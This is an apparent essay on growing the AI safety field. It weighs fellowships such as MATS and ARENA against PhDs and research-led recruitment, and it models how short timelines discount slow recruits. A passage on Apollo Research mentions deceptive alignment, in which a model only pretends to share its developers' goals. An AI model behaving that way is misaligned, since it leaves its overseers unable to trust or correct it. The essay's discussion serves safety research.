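The MATS figure has come down slightly. For its ninth cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 worked in the field. The 2024 alumni survey gave 78%, but that included 29% who were doing alignment research independently, which may not be a lasting job. Only 46% of alumni answered that survey. If none of the others had stayed in the field, the true share would have been 36%. It was surely higher, but the result can depend heavily on people who don't reply. MATS does not say on its website how many alumni it traced for the latest figure.

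More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's programme since early 2025. It doesn't require a PhD, earlier publications or machine learning experience, so it can bring in people from physics or mathematics without sending them back to university. The share who join the company is harder to interpret. Anthropic chooses the fellows, supervises them for four months and then decides whom to hire, so for many the fellowship is partly a long job interview. Some would probably have got a safety job without it, and Anthropic might have hired other people for the same posts.

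ARENA's report is the most detailed but has the least evidence of new jobs. ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, and 26 people finished. The six with jobs lined up had all received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of the five-week course, and 13 were applying for jobs or planned to. In ARENA's sixth cohort, four people had confirmed offers when the course ended, but some of those offers may have been to continue existing work. Most people leave ARENA still looking for a job, and measuring how long they take to find one would require a later follow-up.

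The course seems to save some time. Participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks instead of five. One said that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", so some people may never have learned the material without the course. Participants' ratings of their own skills rose a lot, for example from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 for evaluating language models, but they gave the higher ratings just after spending five weeks on the subject.

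BlueDot's figure is the largest but the least useful for measuring speed, because it has no time limit. It would include someone who took a course years ago and found a safety job this autumn. The programmes' figures also overlap. Eight of ARENA's 26 finishers arrived from safety work or fellowships, and one person could take a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then MATS, and count as a success for all three. That person's total training time would be the sum of the time spent in each programme.

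### How many would have come anyway?

The share of a programme's alumni who work in AI safety can be far higher than the share who work in it because of the programme. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, is one of the few programmes where anyone has tried to measure the difference. In an outside assessment commissioned by its organisers, 17 of 24 former participants who answered a survey worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, but only four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.

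The assessors also looked up the publication records of 101 people from three online camps. They found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight people, about 8% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after attending. The method is rough, because it misses people who contribute without publishing and could count some who would have switched anyway. The directors of the assessing firm were also camp alumni. But if a similar share of the MATS alumni working in the field had earlier research experience, a 75% employment rate would be compatible with a much smaller effect on the size of the field.

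We can't assume the gap is the same. MATS lasts longer, pays people and gives them experienced mentors, so it may change more careers. It also accepts about one in 18 applicants, and people that strong may be more likely to enter the field without help.

In the 2025 alumni survey, respondents most often said that MATS had helped them by improving their skills (32 mentions), but 30 people named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make somebody more useful wherever they work, but a stronger CV may only help one candidate get a job ahead of another, in which case the field doesn't grow. How often that happens depends on whether the field is short of jobs or of people to fill them.

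MATS could use its own records to get a decent estimate of what its fellowship adds. In summer 2026 it put about 63 people on a waiting list, and mentors turned down hundreds more. MATS has found that applications poorly predict how mentors later rate fellows, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation depending on the cohort. Some people who just missed out must therefore be very similar to some who got in, and MATS could compare the two groups two years later. Neither MATS nor anyone else seems to have published such a comparison. In its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS admits that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be" and says it wants to measure what each extra fellow contributes.

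### When does the clock start?

In 2015, during Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him start part-time safety research alongside his PhD. In early 2023 he paused the PhD to join MATS, and came to think that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. He founded Apollo Research because nobody was testing models for it.

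Hobbhahn told Bergal that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda and found some of his first staff. The lead time was months if measured from MATS, but about eight years if measured from the book. Crediting MATS with Apollo doesn't mean crediting it with those eight years, in which Hobbhahn learned machine learning and decided what he wanted to do with it.

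A funder who wanted more organisations like Apollo by 2029 could pay for fellowships for people at the career stage Hobbhahn had reached in 2023. Handing out books to new students would probably be too slow. But the fellowships only work while there are enough people at that stage, and earlier outreach helped to prepare many of them. If timelines are short, it makes sense to recruit these people without worrying much about preparing others to follow them. If transformative AI takes 15 years, neglecting new students would be a mistake.

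The other career histories that Bergal collected follow a similar pattern. Nanda came across AI safety through online fiction at 14, and after finishing his degree in 2020 he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he did three safety internships in a year and then joined Anthropic. He described the first internship as "kind of useless impact wise" and the second as not very impactful either, so he mostly got skills from them and a sense that AI safety was a real career.

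Max Nadeau moved faster. At a workshop in 2022, he was offered a job as a teaching assistant on Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material, and the job led to an internship. But he had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, and he had learned practical machine learning at college. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at the funder, guessed that having friends in Oxford who thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner.

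Bergal says these people were chosen because they had done well, so their stories can't give us an average. They do make the claim of "less than a year" easier to believe when applied to people who have the skills and are ready to commit. The process often takes much longer when counted from the moment somebody first hears about AI safety.

### The delays in outreach

Fellowships take time to set up, and supporters of faster recruitment sometimes leave this out by comparing a PhD with a fellowship that already exists. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, worked through the example of a new local AI safety group. The organisers take two years to develop good programmes and two more to expand them, then run the group for five. Members take five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of effective research, which brings the total to 19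 years.

Leong's total overstates the delay because it includes all the time the group would need to reach its full potential. On the same assumptions, a student who joined in the first year could be doing capable research in the sixth, while the organisers were still running the group. The delay depends most on the assumption that training takes five years. If members needed only one year, as Bergal says some do, the first could contribute in the group's second year.

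In 2022, one person who replied to Leong questioned that assumption, having the impression that many top safety researchers had been good almost immediately or after about a year. Thomas Woodside accepted the long delay and concluded, more harshly than Leong, that if artificial general intelligence was five years away, recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all, though talking to executives, policymakers and established machine learning researchers still could. Someone else asked whether short timelines shouldn't push people out of community-building and into alignment research. Leong said more confidence in short timelines would make that option more attractive, but thought most of humanity's chance of survival might lie in scenarios where AI takes longer.

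The history of MATS suggests that Leong was right about how long programmes take to expand. MATS trained about 157 people in its first four programmes, from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. By August 2026 it had 631 alumni and was offering about 120 places in a single cohort. It needed years to find mentors and staff and develop a working selection process, and a new fellowship starting today would probably need some of that time too.

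This is a reason to expand existing programmes before founding new ones, at least for anyone who expects transformative AI by 2030. Bergal encourages people to do both. Founding a programme takes less time when the founders can copy one that already works, or when the programme is short, such as a weekend workshop. Even so, a fellowship founded in 2027 would probably train far more people in 2029 than in its first year, and on the shortest forecasts 2029 would be too late. Expansion is also limited, since MATS can't take on more fellows than its mentors can supervise.

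### MATS and Redwood

Buck Shlegeris compared MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of growth. He runs Redwood and has good reason to prefer its approach, but he told Bergal that MATS "looks at the very least competitive" and had helped to produce a huge amount of research he was happy to have. He also conceded that people were right to work on MATS early on, but that is a judgement about the past. MATS started when transformative AI seemed further away, and its first fellows have had about five years to be useful, while someone who starts in January may have much less.

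Bergal proposed that many recent hires at research organisations should instead found or help to lead capacity-building organisations. Shlegeris was more cautious. He didn't know how many of them could do it, but thought that anyone who could should strongly consider it. He encourages Redwood's staff to spend some time on capacity-building. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks that people who do direct research should spend more time on capacity-building.

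In practice, the two approaches overlap. Redwood's researchers mentor for MATS, and Adam Kaufman joined Redwood that way. He came across the field through a reading group at Harvard, talked to Shlegeris at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and then took time off from his degree to work there. The reading group got him interested, but he also needed a research group with time to supervise him. Experienced researchers who take on someone like Kaufman do less of their own research now in return for help that may arrive within months.

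## How much is a late recruit worth?

A recruit who becomes useful in nine months is worth more than an equally good one who takes five and a half years, because transformative AI may arrive in the meantime. To make up for the delay, the late recruit has to be about 1.4 times as good if the median arrival time is ten years away, and about five times as good if it is two years away. But a two-year median also leaves the early recruit little time to work, so short timelines weaken the case for training programmes as well as for research-led growth.

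### Growth first, research later

When human-level AI seemed decades away, there was a strong argument for growing the field first and doing most of the research later. Ord (2014) made it in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* by asking how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it.

The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and it is one reason to wait. Someone could spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

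Ord also gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- Course setting means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction. A correction does more good the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or anything else that lasts. People who get a degree early in their careers have more years in which to use it.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although growth levels off once the most easily interested people have joined.
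- Serial depth matters when people have to finish one stage before they can start the next, as builders do with the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra workers can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this one.

So growth, self-improvement and course setting should mostly come early, and direct work should mostly come late, but early enough to complete the stages that have to happen in order. Ord added that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

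This reasoning assumed that human-level AI was decades away. In the survey Ord used, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher put that date at 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for growth to produce results. With only five years left, growth has much less time to do so. Nearsightedness is less of a problem, because researchers can experiment on systems close to the ones they are worried about. Serial depth also becomes a reason to start the research now.

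Even with long timelines, Ord's argument doesn't favour outreach over research-led growth, because he counts a paper that brings in researchers as growth. He allowed that early research might attract "a wealth of mainstream academic attention" and so greatly increase the number of people who later work on the problem. He also thought a movement would struggle to survive if its ideas stayed too abstract. A commenter on the essay went further, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk.

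Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for direct work now. Later work may come too late to matter, so we should discount its value. And if AI comes soon, only people already working on the problem can help, whereas many others will have time to join them if it comes late. Each hour of work therefore achieves more in the early scenarios, as long as extra work has diminishing returns.

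Cotton-Barratt compared the value of extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years with that of extra work on AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. Their median answers implied that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt then assumed the opposite extreme, that all the benefit comes from work attracting more work, and work on the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so much that swapping one person's for another's could reverse the answer.

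### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how the discount depends on timelines. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, at a rate h, so the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht). A recruit of quality q has a lead time of L years, then does q units of useful work a year until transformative AI arrives, after which further work is worth nothing. Adding up the expected work gives:

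value = q · e^(−hL) / h

The term e^(−hL) is the chance that the recruit starts before AI arrives, and 1/h is the average number of years they then have. That average is the same however late they start, because the yearly chance of AI arriving never changes.

The median arrival time, m = 0.69/h, is easier to think about than h. A two-year median means about a 29% chance of arrival in the next year, and a ten-year median means about 7%. If one recruit takes D years longer than another to become useful, the slower one must be 2^(D/m) times as good to break even, so every additional m years of delay doubles the required quality.

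A person with the right skills might need roughly nine months to get through a mentored fellowship and start contributing. A student who starts a PhD because of a paper, and does nothing useful until near the end, needs closer to five and a half years. The values below are expected years of work from recruits of equal quality.

| Median arrival time | Recruit useful in 9 months | Recruit useful in 5.5 years | Break-even quality ratio |
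|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 6.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 13.7 | 9.9 | 1.4 |

With a median AI timeline of ten years, a PhD that makes someone 40% better at research is just about worth the wait. With a two-year median, it would have to make them more than five times as good. The required improvement is much smaller if the student does useful work earlier. A student who produces a good safety paper three years from now would need to be only 2.2 times as good as the early recruit, even with a two-year median.

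The result would be worse for late recruits if everyone knew when transformative AI would arrive. A recruit would then be worth q for each year of useful work before that date, and nothing if they started after it. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly five years, no amount of talent could make up for a lead time of five and a half. With a five-year median and a constant yearly chance of arrival, the late recruit needs to be only 1.9 times as good. People who reject slow recruitment because AI will "probably" come first are treating the median arrival date as if it were certain.

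*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, gives an example of how misleading this can be. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it, and the options tie because five times 1.4 is seven. If transformative AI instead had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't arrived already, the degree would be worth taking whenever the median arrival date was more than about 4.1 years away.

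Assuming a constant yearly chance of AI arriving may overstate the value of late recruits, though. Even with a two-year median, it leaves a 15% chance that AI takes more than five and a half years to arrive. Someone who is confident that AI will arrive around 2028 should put that chance lower, and therefore require a higher ratio.

### Doing research or running a programme

An experienced researcher deciding whether to spend a year running a training programme also has to count the research they would give up. Suppose a year of research produces 1 unit of useful work now and 0.2 of a late recruit, or one recruit every five years. Suppose also that a year of running a programme produces half an early recruit, and that all recruits are as good as the researcher. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

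| Median arrival time | Value of a year of research | Value of a year running a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 years | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The programme is worth far more than the researcher's own work with a ten-year median, but only about the same with a two-year one. Recruits still take nine months to become useful, but they have far less time to work afterwards. Shortening the median from ten years to two cuts the value of an early recruit by a factor of six and a late recruit by a factor of 23, while the researcher's own work this year keeps its full value. With a one-year median, the research would be worth 1.0 and the programme 0.4.

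The objection to research-led growth is right about late recruits, but it doesn't follow that researchers should switch to faster recruiting. In this example, the people that research attracts account for two-thirds of its value with a ten-year median, but only 8% with a two-year median. A researcher who expects AI that soon should choose projects for what they might discover, and hardly worry about whether they will interest newcomers.

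Funders face a similar choice between spending money now and investing it to spend later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimated that they were spending at most 3%.

### What the comparison depends on

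The most important input is how many people a programme brings into the field who wouldn't have joined anyway. To match a year of research, a year of running the programme must add about 0.2 such recruits if the median AI timeline is ten years, 0.5 if it is two years and 1.2 if it is one year.

Arb Research estimated that 5% to 10% of AI Safety Camp participants would become safety researchers because of the camp. At that rate, an organiser would have to support between five and ten participants a year to produce half a recruit. If nobody who ignored Arb's survey had changed career because of the camp, the rate would be only 1.6%, and each organiser would need about 31 participants a year. Programmes also take mentors' time, which should count as lost research.

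The quality of the recruits matters just as much. If they are half as good as the researcher who recruits them, the programme is still better with a ten-year median, by 3.4 to 2.0, but research is better with a two-year median, by 1.0 to 0.6. A very good researcher therefore has more reason to keep doing research than an average one, unless they can attract people as good as themselves.

Research does better if papers attract people who already work in machine learning. If its recruits also take nine months to become useful, research beats the programme if the median is less than about 2.8 years away. If it also attracted as many people as the programme, it would be better on any timeline, because it would produce the same growth plus the research. The emergent misalignment papers make nine months plausible, but they don't show that papers attract as many new people as programmes do.

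Recruits can also recruit others, which the model leaves out. The technical field has been doubling in a little over three and a half years. If all of that growth came from its members bringing in others, one extra researcher today would lead to two extra researchers by mid-2030. With a two-year median, the expected work from someone who starts immediately would then rise from 2.9 years to 6.4. If the median is longer than the doubling time, the expected total has no limit, at least until growth levels off in the way Ord described. This is the best argument for putting growth first on long timelines, but it overstates how much of the field's growth comes from its own members, since funding and the release of ChatGPT also brought people in. And Global Priorities Project's *How valuable is movement growth?* takes it as obvious that movement building can't always beat direct work, since somebody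 eventually has to do the research.

The model also treats every year of work before AI arrives as equally valuable. *Timelines to what?* instead tries giving work a weight of 3 if the most important decisions come before 2029, 1 if they come between 2029 and 2036, and 1/3 if they come later. Work counts for more if AI comes soon because fewer people will have worked on the problem, and those who do can aim at companies and techniques they already know. With these weights, the master's degree is no longer worth taking. The author says the weights could be "totally wrong", because they come from a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

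Ord now makes a similar point, although his median for transformative AI is 2038. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he says that direct work is likely to be more neglected now than later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But as its title suggests, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether work does more good if timelines are short.

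### Estimates for real programmes

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published cost-effectiveness models of several field-building programmes, measured in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist at peak productivity, whose ability is average for the machine learning community. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other work counts for more or less. For example, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one.

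As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains, CAIS estimated a person's QARYs by multiplying these weights together for each point in their career and adding up the results over 60 years:

QARYs = job weight × ability × total over time of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs its participants produce with it, minus the number they would have produced without it.

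CAIS starts with a made-up programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, with a research career that would start in two years and end 60 years from now. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. Before any discount for time, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students are worth 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

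The estimates for real programmes also include the other adjustments. CAIS compared these estimates with the cost of paying a talented scientist or PhD student to work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| CAIS summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
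| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

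The events for professionals do best mainly because they cost little per person. The social cost about $15 per attendee, and CAIS counted anyone who stayed more than about five minutes. Many attendees could already do research, so the events only had to change what they worked on. CAIS warned that a social can't use much more money, and that most of the inputs to the student models were first guesses. CAIS also had a stake in the results, although it rated its own summer course near the bottom.

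One reader of the comparison with paying researchers directly couldn't see how one year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 years of research. The figure came from CAIS assuming a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which small discounts for time and productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student gets the same advantages but counts as a tenth of a scientist and works at about half of peak productivity. Another reader found that every ability setting in the published code was one, and asked where the tenfold figure came from.

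This assumption matters a lot, because CAIS assumed that most programme participants had roughly average ability. If the directly funded scientist also had average ability, $1 million of direct funding would yield about 17 QARYs instead of 170, and the student group would look eight times better than direct funding instead of slightly worse.

A reader of CAIS's estimates for professionals was surprised that a social could be worth about half a QARY per attendee. By this reader's calculation, CAIS had assumed the event made the average attendee's research about 25% more relevant to safety. Nobody had compared how attendees' research changed after the event with how the research of similar people who didn't attend changed. CAIS said its method for estimating relevance wasn't robust, and that different plausible views about relevance could change the results a thousandfold.

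### A steeper discount

CAIS assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed. At that rate, one year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a student entering the third year of university would finish a PhD. This discount, together with adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, cut the estimates for student programmes by a factor of 20 to 70 and those for professional programmes by a factor of about 14.

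A 20% annual discount has the same effect as a constant 20% chance each year that transformative AI arrives, which gives a median arrival time of 3.1 years. But CAIS chose 20% mainly because research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who start early face less competition and have more influence over where the topic goes. CAIS thought even 30% was plausible, and that shorter timelines would be a reason to raise the figure. Others might prefer a negative discount because they think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models.

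If the 20% discount doesn't already allow for AI arriving, a two-year median arrival time raises the total discount to about 43% a year. One year of research now would then be worth about 95 years of research done eight years from now. Compared with the 20% discount alone, the higher rate reduces the value of funding a scientist's work over the next year by about 15%, a long research career that starts now by about 60%, and one that starts in eight years by about 98%.

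The Atlas Fellowship would therefore lose the most value, because its participants are still at school. The student group does better than the other student programmes when the discount is very high, because some of its members are already doing PhDs. Even so, its value would fall further below that of paying the scientist directly.

The NeurIPS social would still be far more cost-effective than direct funding under any of these discounts. Its estimate is more sensitive to the guess about how much the social changed people's research. If it made attendees' work 0.15% more relevant instead of 25%, the social would be no more cost-effective than funding the scientist.

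## Do short timelines favour better researchers over more of them?

Short timelines favour recruiting people who are already good at research over spending years training others. They don't settle whether the field should recruit a few excellent people or many ordinary ones, which depends mostly on how well anyone can recognise excellence in advance.

People who want the field to put quality first may mean that it should choose stronger people or that it should train people for longer. Suppose a safety team can hire either someone who already does research and will be useful in three months, or someone who needs two years of training. Assume also that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year. If the median arrival date is two years away, the trainee must end up 1.8 times as good as the researcher to be worth the wait. If it is ten years away, the trainee need only be 1.1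 times as good.

Choosing candidates more carefully takes much less time. If a team spends six extra months looking for better candidates, the candidates' quality has to rise by about 19% to justify the delay if the median timeline is two years, and by about 4% if it is ten.

If the candidates could all start on the same day, timelines wouldn't affect the choice between them. One strong researcher is better than two weaker ones if the strong one does more than twice as much good as either, and the chance that AI comes first reduces everyone's expected work by the same proportion. So anyone who argues that short timelines favour fewer, better researchers needs another reason, such as the time experienced researchers would spend supervising the weaker ones.

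### How unequal is research output?

The main argument for being selective is that a few people produce much of the valuable research. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and 11 with three. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, Lotka's law implies that 61% of authors write only one and the most productive 10% write about 55% of all papers.

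Paper counts are a crude measure of value. The head of a large laboratory may sign dozens of papers that other people mostly wrote, which exaggerates the inequality between researchers. But some papers matter far more than others, so the value of research could be concentrated among even fewer researchers than paper counts suggest. Leo Gao, in *leogao's Shortform*, describes research impact as "super super long tailed" and doubts that research is worth doing unless you aim for the tail. This is his impression, and nobody seems to have measured the distribution for AI safety.

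Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate ability from luck in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They studied when 2,887 physicists, and scientists in other fields, published their most influential papers. Scientists usually publish most when they are young, but once the researchers allowed for this, a scientist's top paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in their sequence of publications. In their model, a paper's impact is a personal factor, Q, multiplied by a luck term that varies from paper to paper. Q differs between scientists but stays stable throughout a career, and they could use it to predict later citations and prizes.

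If Q measures ability, the study is evidence against the idea that long experience makes researchers better, because the physicists' typical paper didn't improve as they got older. However, the study doesn't show whether a PhD improves ability. Most physicists publish their first papers during a doctorate, so the training could have raised their Q before they had much of a record to measure. Q may also include lasting advantages that have little to do with ability, such as a job at a famous university.

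The finding about timing is more encouraging for recruits with little time, because newly trained researchers don't need decades of seniority before they can do their best work. If a researcher would write 30 papers in a full career but has time for only six before transformative AI arrives, there is a one in five chance that those six include the best of the 30, even if they are the first six.

### Can anyone spot the best people in advance?

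Q is only useful for choosing people who have already published several papers. A funder could look up an established machine learning researcher's record, though it may be a weaker guide once the researcher changes topic. Most applicants to training programmes have little or no publication record.

Formal qualifications can mislead too. *AI safety researcher career review* describes a man called Daniel who got a research job after preparing for the interview for six weeks, instead of spending perhaps six years on a PhD. It also describes Chris Olah, who has no undergraduate degree and whose work on circuits helped to start mechanistic interpretability. An employer that insisted on doctorates would have rejected both. However, careers advisers have reason to pick encouraging examples, and Olah is exceptional among people without degrees.

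The share of variation that MATS applications explain in mentors' later ratings of fellows implies a correlation of 0.28 to 0.58. Suppose a programme's scores are related to ability this strongly, and it accepts one applicant in 18, as MATS did in summer 2026. If scores and ability both follow a bell curve, the programme would admit between 19% and 48% of the most able 1% of its applicants, compared with 6% under a lottery. Selection would be much better than chance but would still turn away at least half of this top 1%.

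The real figures could be higher or lower. MATS could compare scores with ratings only for the people it admitted. They were more alike than the full applicant pool, which usually makes a test look less predictive than it is. But a mentor's opinion after 12 weeks is an imperfect measure of how much good someone's research will do.

### The case for numbers

If selectors miss many of the best people, one answer is to admit more applicants and judge them by their work. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* favours this approach. It urges more young people in the effective altruism movement to try technical safety work, but accepts that other paths could be better for some of them.

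Very unequal output makes this argument stronger. Under Lotka's law, doubling the number of recruits roughly doubles the number of papers you can expect from the most productive one, up to the limit of what one person can write. If output followed a bell curve, a larger group would have only a slightly better top performer. Inequality is therefore a good reason to recruit widely unless you can tell who the best people are, in which case it is a good reason to be selective.

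More researchers can also try more directions. Gao thinks most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction. If each researcher has a 2% chance of finding a direction that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with 50 researchers and 87% with 100. Fifty researchers with a 4% chance each would also reach 87%, so in this example, better judgement that doubles each researcher's chance is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers.

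This assumes newcomers choose their research directions independently. If 30 of them all follow up the same popular paper, they make far fewer than 30 separate attempts. Adding people helps most when recruits come from different backgrounds or have mentors who disagree with each other.

Wide recruitment also takes time, because somebody has to find out which recruits are good. A three-month fellowship can do this fairly quickly, even if the median timeline is two years. Admitting a large group of PhD students and waiting five years to see who does well would take far too long.

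### Gleave's case for the PhD

The case for training better researchers rather than more of them is strongest for research leads. Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, considers them one of the field's main shortages, because they can develop new agendas and teach junior researchers to do the same. Becoming a research lead typically takes about five years.

The main argument for spending those years on a PhD is mentoring. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone may find out only twice a year whether their judgement was sound. An experienced supervisor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets far more practice at judging ideas. They can also learn from postdocs, older students and other professors, who will sometimes disagree with the supervisor.

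Gleave compares this with two common alternatives:

- Independent researchers have the freedom to follow their own ideas but usually lack a mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that occasional comments on a document aren't enough. The problem is smaller in areas where experiments give quick answers, such as mechanistic interpretability.
- Research contributors, such as engineers at AI companies, carry out other people's ideas. They often learn engineering faster than a PhD student would, but get less practice at setting an agenda.

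PhD students usually have considerable freedom and three to five years of funding, which Gleave thinks is enough time to attempt two or more ambitious research agendas. They also learn to influence people outside the safety field by writing for the wider machine learning community.

Gleave doesn't recommend a PhD for everyone, or even for most roles, and says that someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer should join a great team instead. Gleave also acknowledges that supervision varies a lot, that many students have mental health problems, and that a PhD does little to teach people to judge whether a result matters for safety. Gleave's largest concession is that spending five years becoming a research lead "looks unattractive" if transformative AI is likely within five years. If it is ten years away, the plan looks much better, because it leaves about five years to contribute.

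That concession matters more now than in 2024. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A student who started a PhD this autumn would still be in its early years then. If that forecast is right, Gleave's reasoning counts against a PhD for anyone who wouldn't do useful safety research until the end of it.

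### Does a PhD make people better?

Several people who replied to Gleave doubted the quality of PhD training. One commenter said that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud, so a student without an honest and capable supervisor would learn more in almost any other job. Someone replied that much of this criticism was fair, but that even an ordinary PhD teaches basic habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. Safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring often omits these steps.

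Another commenter, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that less than 1% of the time had gone into learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. Lack of computing power can also limit what students learn. In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, someone who quit a doctorate recalls regularly having ideas for experiments but not pursuing them because they lacked the computing power.

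People also disagreed about whether universities are still the main place to train researchers. One commenter argued that only academia would produce high-quality researchers at scale over the next few years, and that MATS was impressive but tiny. Someone else bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs. One such person, who had no undergraduate degree, had published machine learning papers without much mentoring before joining OpenAI, where a manager mentored them directly. They warned others not to generalise from their unusual case.

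The best suggestion for short timelines was to recruit more people who already have PhDs. They still need time to learn about AI safety, but they have already finished the slowest part of their training.

### "Within ten years"

In *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, Leake distinguished between expecting transformative AI in about ten years and expecting it within ten years. If it comes in about ten years, a student can train for five and work for five, but "within ten years" could mean nine years or one. Leake said that, depending on their distribution over dates, people who expect it within ten years shouldn't wait five years to start research.

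Richard Ngo replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every future. If a PhD made someone's research three times better, which Ngo thought plausible because research is heavy-tailed, doing research for half as long could well be the better choice. Ngo was defending this reasoning more than PhDs themselves, and generally advises people worried about existential risk against doctorates that don't contribute directly to alignment.

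We can check Ngo's claim by working out the break-even quality ratio for a five-year delay. It depends on what someone believes about when AI will arrive:

| Belief about when AI arrives | Break-even quality ratio | Is research three times as good worth the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| In exactly 10 years | 2.0 | Yes |
| Within 10 years, with every date equally likely | 4.0 | No |
| Same chance every year, 10-year median | 1.4 | Yes |
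| Same chance every year, 5-year median | 2.0 | Yes |
| Same chance every year, 2-year median | 5.7 | No |

Leake was right about the wording. If AI is certain to arrive within ten years and every date is equally likely, someone who starts now can expect five years of work, while someone who waits five years can expect only 1.25 years. Even if waiting makes their research three times as good, it doesn't make up for the lost time.

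But Leake also gave the example of a ten-year half-life, which means that AI has the same chance of arriving each year and that the median wait is ten years. The PhD looks better in this case than when AI arrives in exactly ten years, because AI sometimes takes much longer. Ngo made the related point that the average wait is longer than the half-life, and here it is 14.4 years.

If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, tripling the quality of research is worth a five-year delay whenever the median arrival date is more than about 3.2 years away. So Ngo's argument holds for many people with fairly short timelines, but not for those who think there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2028.

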